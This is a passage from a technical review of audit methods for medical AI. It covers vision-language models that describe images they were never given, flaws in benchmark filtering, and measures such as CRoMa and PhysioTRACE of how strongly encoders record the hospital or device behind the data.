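In a separate test, the team asked models 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The invented medical findings were biased towards disease. When the team asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common answers. The prompt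 in that experiment falsely said that one image was attached, as hospital software might after a failed upload.

Asadi and colleagues trained a "super-guesser" to test how well a model could answer benchmark questions from the text alone. They fine-tuned a small, text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The underlying language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. However, it had practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and the radiologists had not. The result shows that ReXVQA's wording contains enough regularities for a model to pass the test without the X-rays. It does not show whether the frontier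 models exploit the same regularities.

### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this instruction with leaving out the image and not mentioning it. GPT-5.1 did worse with the instruction on all three benchmarks in the comparison. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it did worse in 23, better in 5 and equally well in 2. A developer who filters questions this way will therefore keep many that models can answer from the text. MMMU-Pro's developers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the rest correctly without images.

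Nobody has established the reason. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also uses patterns in the benchmark that people would not notice when it assumes an image exists. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, so some of those patterns may come from benchmark material in the pretraining data. The practical rule for an audit is to leave out the image without telling the model.

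### Why training lets a model ignore the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the training objective, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best one that uses it, and that the difference is exactly

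I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Here *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question, and H is entropy, as in G-AUDIT's measure of utility. The difference is the uncertainty about the answer that the image removes once the question is known. If the wording of a yes/no question already makes "yes" 95% likely, the image can remove at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. Training on such questions does little to teach a model to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer them.

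Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on four versions of each question: one with its own image, one with a black image, and two with wrong images. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the share of unsuitable images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models also began to refuse some valid images. In four runs of the same model, the share of wrongful refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

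### B-Clean and its selection effect

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to compare models on an existing benchmark, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every candidate model on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove every question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove whatever it answers correctly too.
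4. Test all the candidates on the remaining questions with images, and rank them again.

They applied this to three models, without the optional step. About three quarters of each benchmark disappeared.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
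| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The new gaps between them are about ten and five questions, respectively, so either swap could be due to chance.

B-Clean removes questions that models guess correctly by chance as well as those they can answer from the text, so GPT-5.1's fall from 61.5% to 15.4% can't be read as the part of its score that came from the text. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 five-option questions that all need the image, and three models guess at random without it. The chance that all three miss a given question is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so B-Clean would remove about 488 of the questions.

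The filter also removes a larger share of the easy questions than of the hard ones. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Each of three models gets 90% of the easy questions right with images and 60% without, and 40% of the hard questions right with images and 20% without. With images, each model scores 65% overall. If the models' successes are otherwise independent, the filter leaves 32 easy questions and 256 hard ones, and each model's score drops to 46% even though it uses the images exactly as it did before.

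GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from blind guessing. With only 240 questions this could be bad luck, but the filter makes such scores likely. It deleted every question that any of the models used for filtering answered correctly without the image. If one of those models gives the same answers with the image, it will get every remaining question wrong. A model that took no part in the filtering has an unfair advantage, because the questions it can answer from the text are still there. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the cleaned scores as relative, valid only for comparing the models used to clean the benchmark.

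*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a related filter, along with repairs, to reduce three medical benchmarks to 1,000 questions. Text-only accuracy on these fell to 5.2%, again far below guessing, and accuracy with the full input was only 26.6%. Of 70 errors the researchers classified, the largest group (29) came from faults in the questions or data. This kind of filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because they are hard to answer from the text.

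### Newer models

Wang and colleagues tested 13 open models on 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. The models averaged 62.6% with the full input and 54.0% without the image, a mirage score of 86%. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory results in biology, chemistry and materials science, after removing or revising questions that could be answered from the text. Every model lost accuracy without images, by 14.5 points on average. Average accuracy with images was about 35.5%, so the models kept roughly 59% of it. Newer models clearly do use images, but only 9.2% of the answers without images noted the missing evidence and withheld a conclusion, although the prompt did ask for an answer.

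A model with a high mirage score may still use images when it has them. *PathoJev* (2026) reports results for two sizes of a pathology model on the PathVQA benchmark. With images, the smaller scores 94.6% and the larger 95.1%. Without images, the smaller falls to 62.1% and the larger only to 86.2%. The larger model may score higher without images because it has learned more pathology or memorized more of the benchmark, and it may still use every image it receives.

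Plain accuracy can mislead here too. In *ModaLens* (2026), a chest X-ray test with 3,199 cases, a model that received only the question scored 84.6%, exactly the share of cases where the right answer was "yes". With the X-ray added, it scored 77.3%, so its mirage score would be 109%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, was no better than chance either without the X-ray (50%) or with it (48%).

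### Swapping the image instead of removing it

A model may behave differently without an image simply because it detects that the image is missing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by swapping each X-ray for another patient's, once with the same label for the finding in question and once with the opposite label. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep all its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second.

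| Model | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Swapping the X-ray changed Mistral's answers about as often whether or not the label changed, so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three models used the X-ray, but each kept about half of its correct answers when the new X-ray contradicted them. Removing the image instead would have led to different conclusions about these three. Gemma and Qwen responded similarly to the swaps, but without an X-ray, Gemma declined every question about a finding while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers.

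Lotfinia and colleagues also ran a medical language model that received no images. It scored 55.3% on all the questions, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. Because it nearly always answered "yes", it scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than every multimodal model that used the X-ray. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

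### Degraded images and signs inside the model

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took cases that MedGemma, Google's medical model, had answered correctly and confidently, and added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. They ran every step with and without "I don't know" among the options, and the results below come from the runs that included it. For each dataset, they found the breaking point at which the share of confident correct answers fell to what a constant answer could score. At that point, MedGemma still gave a medical answer for 16% of blurred retinal photographs and 100% of skin lesion images. It answered 37 of 128 radiology questions correctly at every level of noise, including the black image, and the right answer to 34 of those was "no".

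On black retinal images, MedGemma always chose "I don't know" when that option came last and never when it came first or in the middle. An auditor who measures abstention should therefore vary the order of the options.

Removing the image cannot show which answers ignore it when it is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of such answers in the internal activity of two open models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it could not tell without the image. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image with opposite labels. Simple linear probes on the models' main internal pathway were right 57% to 75% of the time on individual benchmarks,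 where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answer was right 45% to 67% of the time. Probes that read the difference in activity between the runs with and without the image reached 97%, but some of that accuracy is expected because the labels come from comparing the same two runs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer from regularities in the text, or from something like a false image that it forms internally. To separate the two, they measured how much the question text raises the log-probability of the right answer, compared with just asking "What is the answer?" For one model the average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where it produced mirages even though the question text made the right answer less likely on average. If they are right, deleting questions that can be answered from the text would remove only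 the first kind of mirage. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that reads an X-ray properly still counts as mirage-like if it would have guessed the same answer without the image.

Developers can also check the image before they release an answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models black and mismatched images. Claude Opus 4.8, the most cautious, still answered about 76% of the time, and the weakest models always answered. Adding a separate encoder that scores how well the image matches the question reduced the answer rate to about 10%. However, its score was no better than chance (AUROC 0.497) at distinguishing the right chest X-ray from another patient's. Such a check can catch a failed upload but not a mix-up between patients.

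### Changing the answer options

The options of a multiple-choice question can contain cues to the answer. The 13 open models in *MedQA-MM* scored 29.7% when given only the options, and *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) also found accuracy above chance without the question or the image. In some questions, the right option is longer or more specific than the others. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the options of 306 such questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, and the models chose the rewritten wrong options more often. The rewriting may also have made those options more plausible, which would exaggerate the effect.

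In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in text-only questions with "None of the other answers". They started with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam benchmark, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. The medical content is unchanged, so a model that works out the answer should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

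| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, altered (of 68) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign of pattern matching, but accuracy could also have fallen because the altered questions are harder. Choosing the best of several options takes less knowledge than being sure that every one of them is wrong. Doctors might lose points as well, but nobody tested them on the altered questions. A second control would replace a wrong option with the same phrase. If accuracy fell there too, the phrase itself would be part of the problem. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning lost least, and all six models date from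 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

### Written rationales

Many models explain their answers, but they can write a detailed account of an X-ray without being given one, so such an account does not prove that the model examined an image. When Asadi and colleagues asked what tissue a non-existent slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and cited filtering units, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited branching fibres. The super-guesser, which cannot process images, wrote some explanations that were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

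A convincing description of an image is evidence that a model used the image only if the model is less likely to write one without it. Suppose a model writes a convincing description 95% of the time when it uses the image and 90% of the time when it does not. Such a description then multiplies the odds that the model used the image by 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, which raises an even chance to about 51%. A confident tone adds no evidence, because the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region radiologists had marked than when it did not.

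A model's rationale is just as unreliable a guide to which cues it used. Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 medical images. Some models had often mentioned the marks in their explanations but were nearly as accurate without them. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-4V in which more than a third of the correct answers to clinical image questions came with a flawed rationale, usually because the model had misread the image.

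A rationale is more useful when it includes details that can't be inferred from the question, such as the side and size of a nodule. A radiologist can check these details against the image. The auditor can then substitute an X-ray with a nodule of a different size on the other side and see whether the description changes to match.

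## Measuring how strongly a model records where its data came from

A model that uses its image may still rely on the wrong part of it. Every pathology laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way, which leaves visible differences in colour and sharpness. If an encoder records these differences, any task head fitted on top of it can use them to identify the hospital. The usual pretraining does nothing to prevent this. Encoders learn from unlabelled images by capturing whatever patterns recur, including those of stains and scanners as well as tissue, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026).

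An auditor can measure how strongly a model's embeddings record the source hospital by training a probe to predict the hospital from an embedding, or by checking whether images from the same hospital lie close together in embedding space.

### Naming the hospital with a probe

The probe takes four steps:

1. Collect patches, which are small squares cut from slides, with equal numbers for every combination of hospital and diagnosis.
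2. Run them through the frozen encoder and store the embeddings.
3. Fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts the hospital from the embeddings of some of the patients.
4. Test it on the remaining patients and compare its accuracy with guessing.

Using equal numbers of each disease from each hospital prevents the probe from identifying the hospital by the disease, a risk familiar from G-AUDIT. In TCGA, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out, each site code stands for one hospital and one type of cancer, so a probe that predicts the code correctly may have detected only the cancer type.

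Testing on new patients keeps the probe from succeeding by recognising individual slides, which differ even within one hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) used nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one hospital. Using embeddings from seven models, a classifier identified a patch's slide 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) probed ten foundation models with 2,000 TCGA patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For every model, logistic regression predicted the centre more accurately (93.2% to 99.3% of patches, depending on the model) than the cancer type (68.9% to 83.0%).

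A probe can predict the centre less accurately because the embedding contains less information overall, including about the cancer type. With a small model designed to be more robust, the probe's accuracy fell to 69.2% for the centre but also to 48.6% for the cancer type.

High accuracy is also less remarkable than it sounds. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, a model pretrained on everyday photographs, as a control. They tested it on Camelyon, a set of lymph node patches from two Dutch hospitals. A classifier that took a vote among each patch's nearest neighbours in DINOv2-B's embedding space identified the hospital with 91% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Apparently, the patches from the two hospitals differ so clearly that a model can tell them apart without any training in pathology.

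### The robustness index

A probe shows that the hospital is in the embedding, but not how prominent it is compared with the biology. De Jong and colleagues therefore proposed the robustness index. For each patch, they find the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, and then calculate

robustness index = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same centre

Here the class is the cancer type. An index above 1 means patches lie closer to others of their own cancer type than to others from their own centre. A neighbour with the same cancer type and centre counts in both the numerator and the denominator.

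Only Virchow2 scored above 1. The table gives the index for six of the models, as Ebbert and Della Corte list it, next to the probe's accuracies. (For the two Virchow models, the accuracies are for a shorter version of the embedding.)

| Model | Centre named correctly | Cancer type named correctly | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 78.6% | 1.20 |
| Virchow | 93.2% | 72.7% | 0.93 |
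| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.74 |

Virchow2 and UNI score almost the same on the probe but differ on the index. The two Phikon models have the highest accuracy for cancer type and the lowest indices in the table. De Jong and colleagues ask whether this accuracy rests partly on features of the centre. It could also come from overlap between the pretraining and test data, because both Phikon models were pretrained on TCGA slides and the test patches also come from TCGA.

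### Errors that follow the centre

To test whether the centre affects predictions, de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the mistakes. They looked for same-centre confounders, which are patches from the same centre but of a different cancer type. If the centre had no influence and all five centres contributed equally, about a fifth of the wrong-class neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For every model, same-centre confounders influenced the errors substantially and significantly.

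A vote among neighbours uses the whole embedding, whereas a fitted task head might learn to ignore the numbers that encode the centre. The team tested this with logistic regression. They counted a neighbour-vote error as centre-related if most of the neighbours had the wrong class and came from the patch's own centre. The patches that most often had such errors were also the ones that logistic regression most often misclassified. This suggests that the centre affects fitted heads too, but the evidence is indirect, because some patches contain too little tissue to identify the cancer and both methods would fail on those regardless of the centre.

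### PathoROB's bounded index

Researchers from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and other groups, including all three members of the earlier team, published a larger benchmark, PathoROB, in June 2026. It has about 100,000 patches in four datasets, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its index has the same name but a different formula, which leaves out the neighbours that share both class and centre:

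index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but from another centre, and OS is the number with another class but from the same centre, each summed over all patches. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that neighbours share a patch's biological class as often as they share its centre.

The change matters because neighbours that share both properties pull the original ratio towards 1. In this invented example, two patches have 50 neighbours each:

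| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same centre | 25 | 45 |
| Same class, other centre | 5 | 1 |
| Other class, same centre | 15 | 3 |
| Other class, other centre | 5 | 1 |
| Original index | 30/40 = 0.75 | 46/48 = 0.96 |
| PathoROB index | 5/20 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

For both patches, three quarters of the neighbours that share only the patch's class or only its centre share the centre. The original index makes the second patch look almost balanced only because it also counts 45 neighbours that don't help distinguish the influence of class from that of centre. Converting one index into the other requires the underlying counts, so Virchow2's 1.20 is not comparable with a PathoROB score.

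Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Very roughly, an image in the best model has seven neighbours of the same class from other centres for every neighbour of a different class from its own centre. In the worst model, it has slightly fewer than one. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). BIFOLD reports that models trained on text reports as well as images also tended to score higher, but that every model recorded the centre to some degree.

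These scores are averages over datasets, and the datasets can disagree widely. Grisi and colleagues recalculated the index for 20 models on three of PathoROB's collections:

| Model | Camelyon (lymph nodes) | TCGA (four cancers) | Oesophagus | Camelyon patches that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 31% |
| UNI | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 17% |

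The last column shows a weakness of the bounded index. PathoROB uses the number of neighbours that classifies the tissue best, which on Camelyon is only 11. Most of those 11 share both class and centre with the patch, so the formula ignores them. A patch whose neighbours are all of this kind contributes nothing to the index. The patches that do contribute differ between models, and UNI's value of 0.11 is calculated from only a tenth of the patches.

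### CRoMa, a margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues designed the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa) to include every patch. For each patch, they search as far as necessary to find the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres and the five nearest patches of another class from the same centre. With *d*(SO) and *d*(OS) as the average distances to these two groups, the margin is

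CRoMa = (*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)) / (*d*(OS) + *d*(SO))

If the average distance is 0.30 between same-class patches and 0.20 between same-centre patches, the margin is (0.20 − 0.30) / 0.50 = −0.20. A negative margin means that patches from the same centre are closer together than patches of the same class. Dividing by the sum removes the overall scale of the distances, which differs greatly between models.

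On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 pathology models and negative for seven. It ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. At 0.20, patches of the other class from the same centre are 1.5 times as far away as patches of the same class from the other centre. UNI's median was −0.03, close to a tie, so its index of 0.11 makes the centre look far more dominant than it is for a typical patch.

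The spread of the margins also differs between models. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but 13% of patches have a zero or negative margin in Virchow2, compared with 23% in CONCH. In every model, the lowest tenth of margins averaged below zero on all three collections. An auditor can check whether these patches come mainly from one hospital or one kind of tumour, though Grisi and colleagues have so far used the margins only to compare models.

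The team also tested whether the margin predicts shortcut learning. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the tissue class from the embeddings, using a series of training sets in which the link between class and centre rose from none to complete. The main test set stayed balanced, so any classifier that relied on the centre lost accuracy there. They measured this loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. In a two-class task, where chance is 0.50, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 counts as a total loss, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 as a loss of about a third.

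The table gives the rank correlation, across the 20 models, between each measure and how well the classifiers kept their accuracy. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical.

| Collection | CRoMa, same centres | PathoROB index, same centres | CRoMa, new centres | PathoROB index, new centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TCGA | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
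| Oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Both measures are good predictors, and CRoMa is hardly better than the index it was meant to improve. A simple neighbour vote that predicts the centre also ranks the models on Camelyon in almost the same order as CRoMa (correlation −0.94). Any of the three will probably do for choosing between encoders. The reason to prefer CRoMa is its scores for individual patches.

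These measures all depend on which class label the auditor picks. Tumour is easy to tell from normal tissue, but a mutation may change the tissue's appearance much less than the stain does. Grisi and colleagues found a hint of this in four models that represent whole slides of prostate tissue. One of the four had a positive median margin when the classes were benign and cancerous, but none did when the classes were six grades of cancer, although the two sets of slides also differed in other ways. An index calculated for tumour detection therefore gives little reassurance about a mutation test, and the auditor should recalculate it with the labels of the actual task.

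### Combining detectors with ShortKit-ML

Probes and neighbour counts can each miss a trace that the embedding stores in an unusual form. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that combines more than 20 detectors, including probes, clustering methods and statistical tests of whether groups differ. The user supplies the embeddings, the task labels and a recorded attribute such as the hospital. Each detector tests for a link between the embedding and the attribute, and the software reports how many detectors found one.

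The team tested 12 detectors on artificial embeddings in which they had shifted a few of the numbers between two groups. Three detectors raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shift. Five flagged a small shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and eight flagged shifts of 0.8 or more. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms but would have missed the small shift.

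The results on real data are for sex, age and race in chest X-rays, not for hospitals in pathology. In one X-ray collection, five of 13 detectors flagged race for every encoder. Three of those five always raise an alarm, and excluding them leaves two of ten. One of the two seems to be a frequency-based test that also flagged every artificial embedding of 512 numbers with no shift, and at least one of the encoders produces longer embeddings than that. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the encoders store race in a form that linear probes miss. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because it could come from a single reliable detector. A count of detectors is useful only if the auditor first runs each one on data of the same embedding size that contains no trace, and discards those that still raise an alarm.

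### A recorded hospital that the task head ignores

An encoder can record the hospital very strongly while the task head doesn't use it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is +10 for hospital A and −10 for hospital B, and the second is +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. A probe predicts the hospital perfectly, and the CRoMa margin is −0.98, nearly the worst possible. Yet a head that uses only the second number classifies every patch from both hospitals correctly.

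Whether fitting produces that head depends on the training labels. The first number helps predict the label if most tumours come from hospital A, and its large size makes it easy to use. It does not help if both hospitals contribute equal shares of tumour and normal patches. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

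A model can carry a strong trace of where its data came from and still perform well on new cases. In Ebbert and Della Corte's comparison, HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, made the slide easiest to identify (90%) and also graded tissue most accurately on slides left out of training (60%, against 47% to 52% for the others). The comparison used only nine slides, so it illustrates the point more than it establishes it. In Grisi and colleagues' test of whole-slide models, MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin and PRISM a clearly positive one, but MOOZY lost slightly less of its above-chance accuracy as the link between class and centre grew stronger (6.5% against 7.8%).

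Models can also fail at a new laboratory without having learned a shortcut. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, used 15 encoders to train classifiers of white blood cells on images from one source, then tested them on three others. With only one source in training, the classifiers could not have learned to associate a scanner with a type of cell. Even so, their F1 scores were nearly perfect on the original source and fell by 34% to 72% on the others. Scores on the original source poorly predicted which encoders would do best elsewhere, with a rank correlation of only 0.27 on the source whose images differed most. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the main measurable change between sources was a shift in the average embedding.

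Fine-tuning can raise the index considerably, but removing the trace of the medical centre is not clearly right. Hospitals' patient populations differ, and de Jong and colleagues doubt that information about the centre can be separated cleanly from medically relevant properties such as cancer risk.

Probes and indices are most useful for choosing an encoder and for deciding which cues to test next. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that traces of the centre a slide came from can carry through to whole-slide predictions, and that how much they do depends on the encoder and on the method that combines the patches. *DDxBasis* (2026) found traces of four variables related to how the images were taken in medical image embeddings, but in a direct test of reliance, only one, the angle of the X-ray view, affected the classifier's ranking of patients by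 more than the preset limit.

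## Testing whether predictions rely on how the data were recorded

A model relies on a cue if its predictions change when the cue, or its link to the label, changes. Developers often judge this indirectly, from how accurately a probe reads the cue or from how well the model does at a new site. Neither measurement is enough, for reasons that point to a better test:

1. A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the cue. The task head may still ignore it.
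2. A drop in performance at a new site shows that something about the new data matters. The patients, the stage of disease and the labelling may all have changed along with the machines.
3. A test of reliance therefore has to change the link between cue and label while keeping the records, the encoder and the head the same. If performance then falls, the head was relying on that link.

Models can encode a cue equally strongly but rely on it to very different degrees. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Alexander Brown and colleagues compared chest X-ray models whose embeddings all allowed a linear predictor to estimate a patient's age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age for some models, trained on data in which age and effusion were unrelated, and by about 47% per decade for others, trained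 on data in which patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average.

A probe's score also depends on the data used for the audit. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to use this artefact as a sign of melanoma. They then pasted the outline into test images, more often into those showing melanoma. As the correlation between the outline and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's importance score for the outline rose too, reaching 12% of the total across 18 artefacts and diagnoses.

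Some cues are so plain in the raw data that almost any network preserves them. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to tell which of six centres had made a brain scan, scoring them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.95 on features from a model pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, and 0.96 on features from an untrained copy with random weights. Probes trained directly on scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, with no network, also scored 0.95. A high probe score is therefore not evidence that pretraining taught the model to recognise the centre, or that a task head uses that information.

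A model can fail a transfer test without having learned to use the scanner as a cue, as happened with the blood cell classifiers of Sharma and Tapadiva. A transfer test can also miss a shortcut. The usual test fits a head on data from one site and evaluates it on data from another. The site never varies in that training data, so the head cannot learn to use it as a cue, but a head fitted later on pooled data from several sites can.

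### How much the embedding reveals

In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) turned the third premise into an audit for foundation models of physiological signals. They applied it to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's. The audit has four steps: Recover, Stress, Intervene and Verify.

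Recover measures how much the embedding reveals about provenance, such as the device or the site. The auditor trains a linear probe to give a probability for each possible provenance, and calculates its Linear Provenance Information (LPI) on *N* test records:

LPI = (1/*N*) Σ log₂ [ *q*(*uᵢ* | *hᵢ*) / *q*₀(*uᵢ*) ]

Here *uᵢ* is the true provenance of record *i*, *hᵢ* is its embedding, *q* is the probe's probability and *q*₀ is how common that provenance was in training. With three equally common devices, a probe that gives the correct device a probability of 0.9 gains log₂(0.9 / 0.333) = 1.43 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. A probe that gives it only 0.05 loses 2.74 bits, so overconfident errors lower the score sharply. An LPI of zero means the probe did no better than the training frequencies.

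The error bars have to reflect the number of people, not the number of trials. One of the team's EEG datasets has 15,312 test trials from only four people. Resampling trials instead of people would have made the error bars 14 to 31 times too narrow.

The team compared LPI with performance after transfer on two collections. For the EEGs, which record a brain response called the P300, provenance means which of three experimental set-ups a recording came from. For the ECGs, from the public collection PTB-XL, it means which of three groups of sites a recording came from. Masked reconstruction pretrains a model by having it fill in hidden parts of a signal. The last three encoders are published foundation models.

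| Encoder | EEG: LPI (bits) | EEG: AUROC after transfer | ECG: LPI (bits) | ECG: AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task only | 0.485 | 0.816 | 0.034 | 0.894 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.917 | 0.628 | 0.007 | 0.706 |
| CBraMod | 0.966 | 0.547 | – | – |
| ECGFounder | – | – | 0.284 | 0.859 |
| MERL | – | – | 0.342 | 0.874 |

Encoders that revealed more about provenance tended to transfer worse on the EEGs, but on the ECGs the encoder that revealed least transferred worst. Mussabayeva and colleagues conclude that the relation changes sign between datasets. The correlation between how much an encoder revealed and how well it transferred, calculated from their full results, is −0.56 across eight encoders on the EEGs and +0.15 across seven on the ECGs.

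The positive correlation depends entirely on the masked-reconstruction encoder, because the correlation across the other six ECG encoders is about −0.9. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of a general pattern, but it is a useful counterexample because the ECG encoder with the lowest LPI transferred worst by a wide margin.

### Reversing the link on the same records

For the Stress step, the auditor fits two linear task heads on the same training embeddings. The exposed head is trained on data in which provenance and diagnosis are linked, and the control head on the same data reweighted so that the two are independent. The auditor then freezes both heads and tests them with the link intact (aligned), absent (independent) and reversed.

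The test records are the same each time, and only their weights change. A record with diagnosis *y* and provenance *u* gets a weight proportional to

π(*y*, *u*) / *p*(*y*, *u*)

where *p* is the share of test records with that combination and π is the share the auditor wants. In the earlier example of two hospitals with 1,000 patients each, the weights are:

| Group | Patients | Aligned | Independent | Reversed |
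|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 800 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 200 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Sick, hospital B | 200 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 800 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Each hospital still counts for 1,000 patients in every column, as does each of the sick and healthy groups. The columns differ only in the link between hospital and disease.

The result is the excess vulnerability *G*:

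*G* = (exposed head's AUROC, aligned − reversed) − (control head's AUROC, aligned − reversed)

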